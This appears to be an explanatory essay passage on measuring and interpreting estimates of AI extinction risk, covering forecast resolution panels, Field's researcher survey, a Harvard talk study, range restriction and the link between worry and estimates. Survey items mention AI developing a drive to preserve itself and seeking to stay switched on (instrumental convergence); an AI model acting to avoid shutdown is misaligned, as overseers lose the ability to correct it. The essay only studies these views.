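The panel will vote to resolve the question about artificial general intelligence, so the institute can score forecasts even if people dispute whether it has arrived. However, forecasters then have to predict other people's opinions as well as the event. Someone who thinks AI will meet the definition in 2040 may expect the panel to take another five years to agree. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects to another of the panel's questions on similar grounds, arguing that even an ideal reasoner would give different answers about the event and about the panel's judgment of it. The essay recommends asking for the probability of the event directly and adding separate questions that can be scored.

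A panel couldn't judge extinction forecasts after an extinction, but it could score forecasts of smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Good forecasts of such events would be more relevant to extinction estimates than good forecasts of hydrogen prices, but they wouldn't show how often a disaster that kills some people grows into one that kills everyone.

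### What goes with high and low concern?

Even if scores can't show which researchers are right, a survey can measure how they differ. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey did not ask for probabilities, so its results concern attitudes that probably go with high and low extinction percentages.

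Answers mostly fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Others saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

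People who knew more of the safety literature were also more concerned. One of its basic ideas is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Familiarity with this idea correlated at −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and people who find the first few arguments silly have little reason to read on.

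Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped to answer this. He randomly gave respondents one of four texts, including a vivid and emotional story about the near future and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the data didn't show a clear effect of any text. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Field also didn't measure what readers felt, and the texts differed in their arguments as well as their emotional tone.

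Estimates did change at the Harvard event in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after a talk by Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI would kill everyone, and a discussion in which the host raised objections. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 61% of people did not change their answers. Among those who had previously heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs.

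People also became more confident, especially the newcomers, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. They could have learned a good argument, or they could equally have been swayed by an hour with a persuasive speaker. There is no way to tell which, because the study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Soares also co-wrote the study, and some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Few in the audience were AI researchers, so the result shows that such estimates can change quickly, but not that researchers' estimates do.

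Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject did not give significantly higher or lower estimates, which seems to conflict with Field's finding. The difference may be due to who attended, since people who knew and cared little about AI risk probably stayed at home.

### When everyone is good with numbers

Neither Field nor the Harvard study measured numeracy. Even if a survey of researchers did, it would probably find only a weak link between numeracy and extinction percentages, because researchers differ less in numeracy than people in general do. A correlation shrinks when a sample varies less, an effect called range restriction. For example, airlines hire only pilots with good eyesight, so differences in eyesight explain little about which of them land most smoothly, even though pilots need to see to land.

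If r is the correlation in the whole population and u is the spread of scores in the restricted group as a fraction of the spread in the population, the correlation in the group is about

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

In the Uppsala sample, the correlation between numeracy and overconfidence had a magnitude of 0.33. If researchers' numeracy scores had 30% of the spread in that sample, the correlation among researchers would be about 0.10, and numeracy would account for 1% of the variation in overconfidence instead of 11%. A survey would need about 700 researchers to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small. If all researchers had the same score, there would be no correlation, and numeracy could not explain why one researcher says 1% and another says 50%.

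Field's data show a similar contrast between topics. Only 2% of his respondents knew little or nothing about logistic regression, a basic statistical method, so familiarity with it could hardly differ between worried and unworried respondents. But 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, so familiarity with that concept could differ much more between the two groups.

If researchers differ little in numeracy, even a harder test such as the Berlin Numeracy Test won't find large differences between them. A weak correlation between their numeracy and their estimates would not show that numeracy has no effect, because high numeracy could raise or lower all their estimates in the same way. To detect that, a survey would have to include less numerate people who know as much about AI, and there may not be many.

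### Does worry raise the estimate, or the estimate cause worry?

Range restriction need not apply to feelings, since equally numerate researchers may feel differently about AI. But neither the Harvard survey nor Field's included a question about how afraid people were. The closest statement in Field's survey was that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". He found that 77% of respondents agreed, but someone can agree with that statement without feeling afraid.

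Suppose a survey measured worry, perhaps with the Berlin emotion questionnaire, and found that worried researchers gave higher extinction percentages. They might have used their feelings as evidence. For example, one researcher might imagine the end of humanity, feel dread, and say 20% because 2% seems too small for something so terrible. But another might work through the arguments, arrive at 20%, and only then become afraid, as most people would if they believed it. Both would report the same worry and the same percentage.

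The correlation between worry and estimates would be the same whichever one caused the other, so it can't distinguish these two researchers, however many people take part. It could also arise if neither affected the other. Believing that AI will act as an agent, or having colleagues who talk about extinction every day, could raise both. People who are already worried may also choose to work on alignment, which would make alignment researchers more worried on average even if the work had no effect on them.

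Worry could even lower an estimate. Someone who builds AI systems for a living may find it painful to believe that those systems could kill everyone, and so settle on a smaller number. The Harvard study mentions that researchers' choice of career could bias their estimates downwards. If dread raised some people's estimates and lowered others', the overall correlation could be close to zero even if feelings affected nearly everyone's estimate.

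Asking the same researchers repeatedly would help a little. If their worry usually rose before their estimates did, that would favour worry as the cause, though alarming news could raise worry at once and the estimate a month later. A better test would be an experiment in which half the researchers recalled a frightening event unrelated to AI, and the other half an ordinary one, before all of them estimated the chance of extinction. Higher estimates in the frightened group would show that fear can raise estimates. To test whether estimates also affect worry, experimenters could give some researchers new evidence about the risk, presented as drily as possible, and see whether their worry changed after their estimates did.

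The experiment with frightening memories would still test incidental fear, which may affect estimates differently from dread of extinction. And if the frightened group said 12% and the calm group 8%, nobody could tell which was closer to the truth. Fear might have distorted the frightened group's judgment, or made them take seriously a possibility that the calm group was too comfortable to consider.
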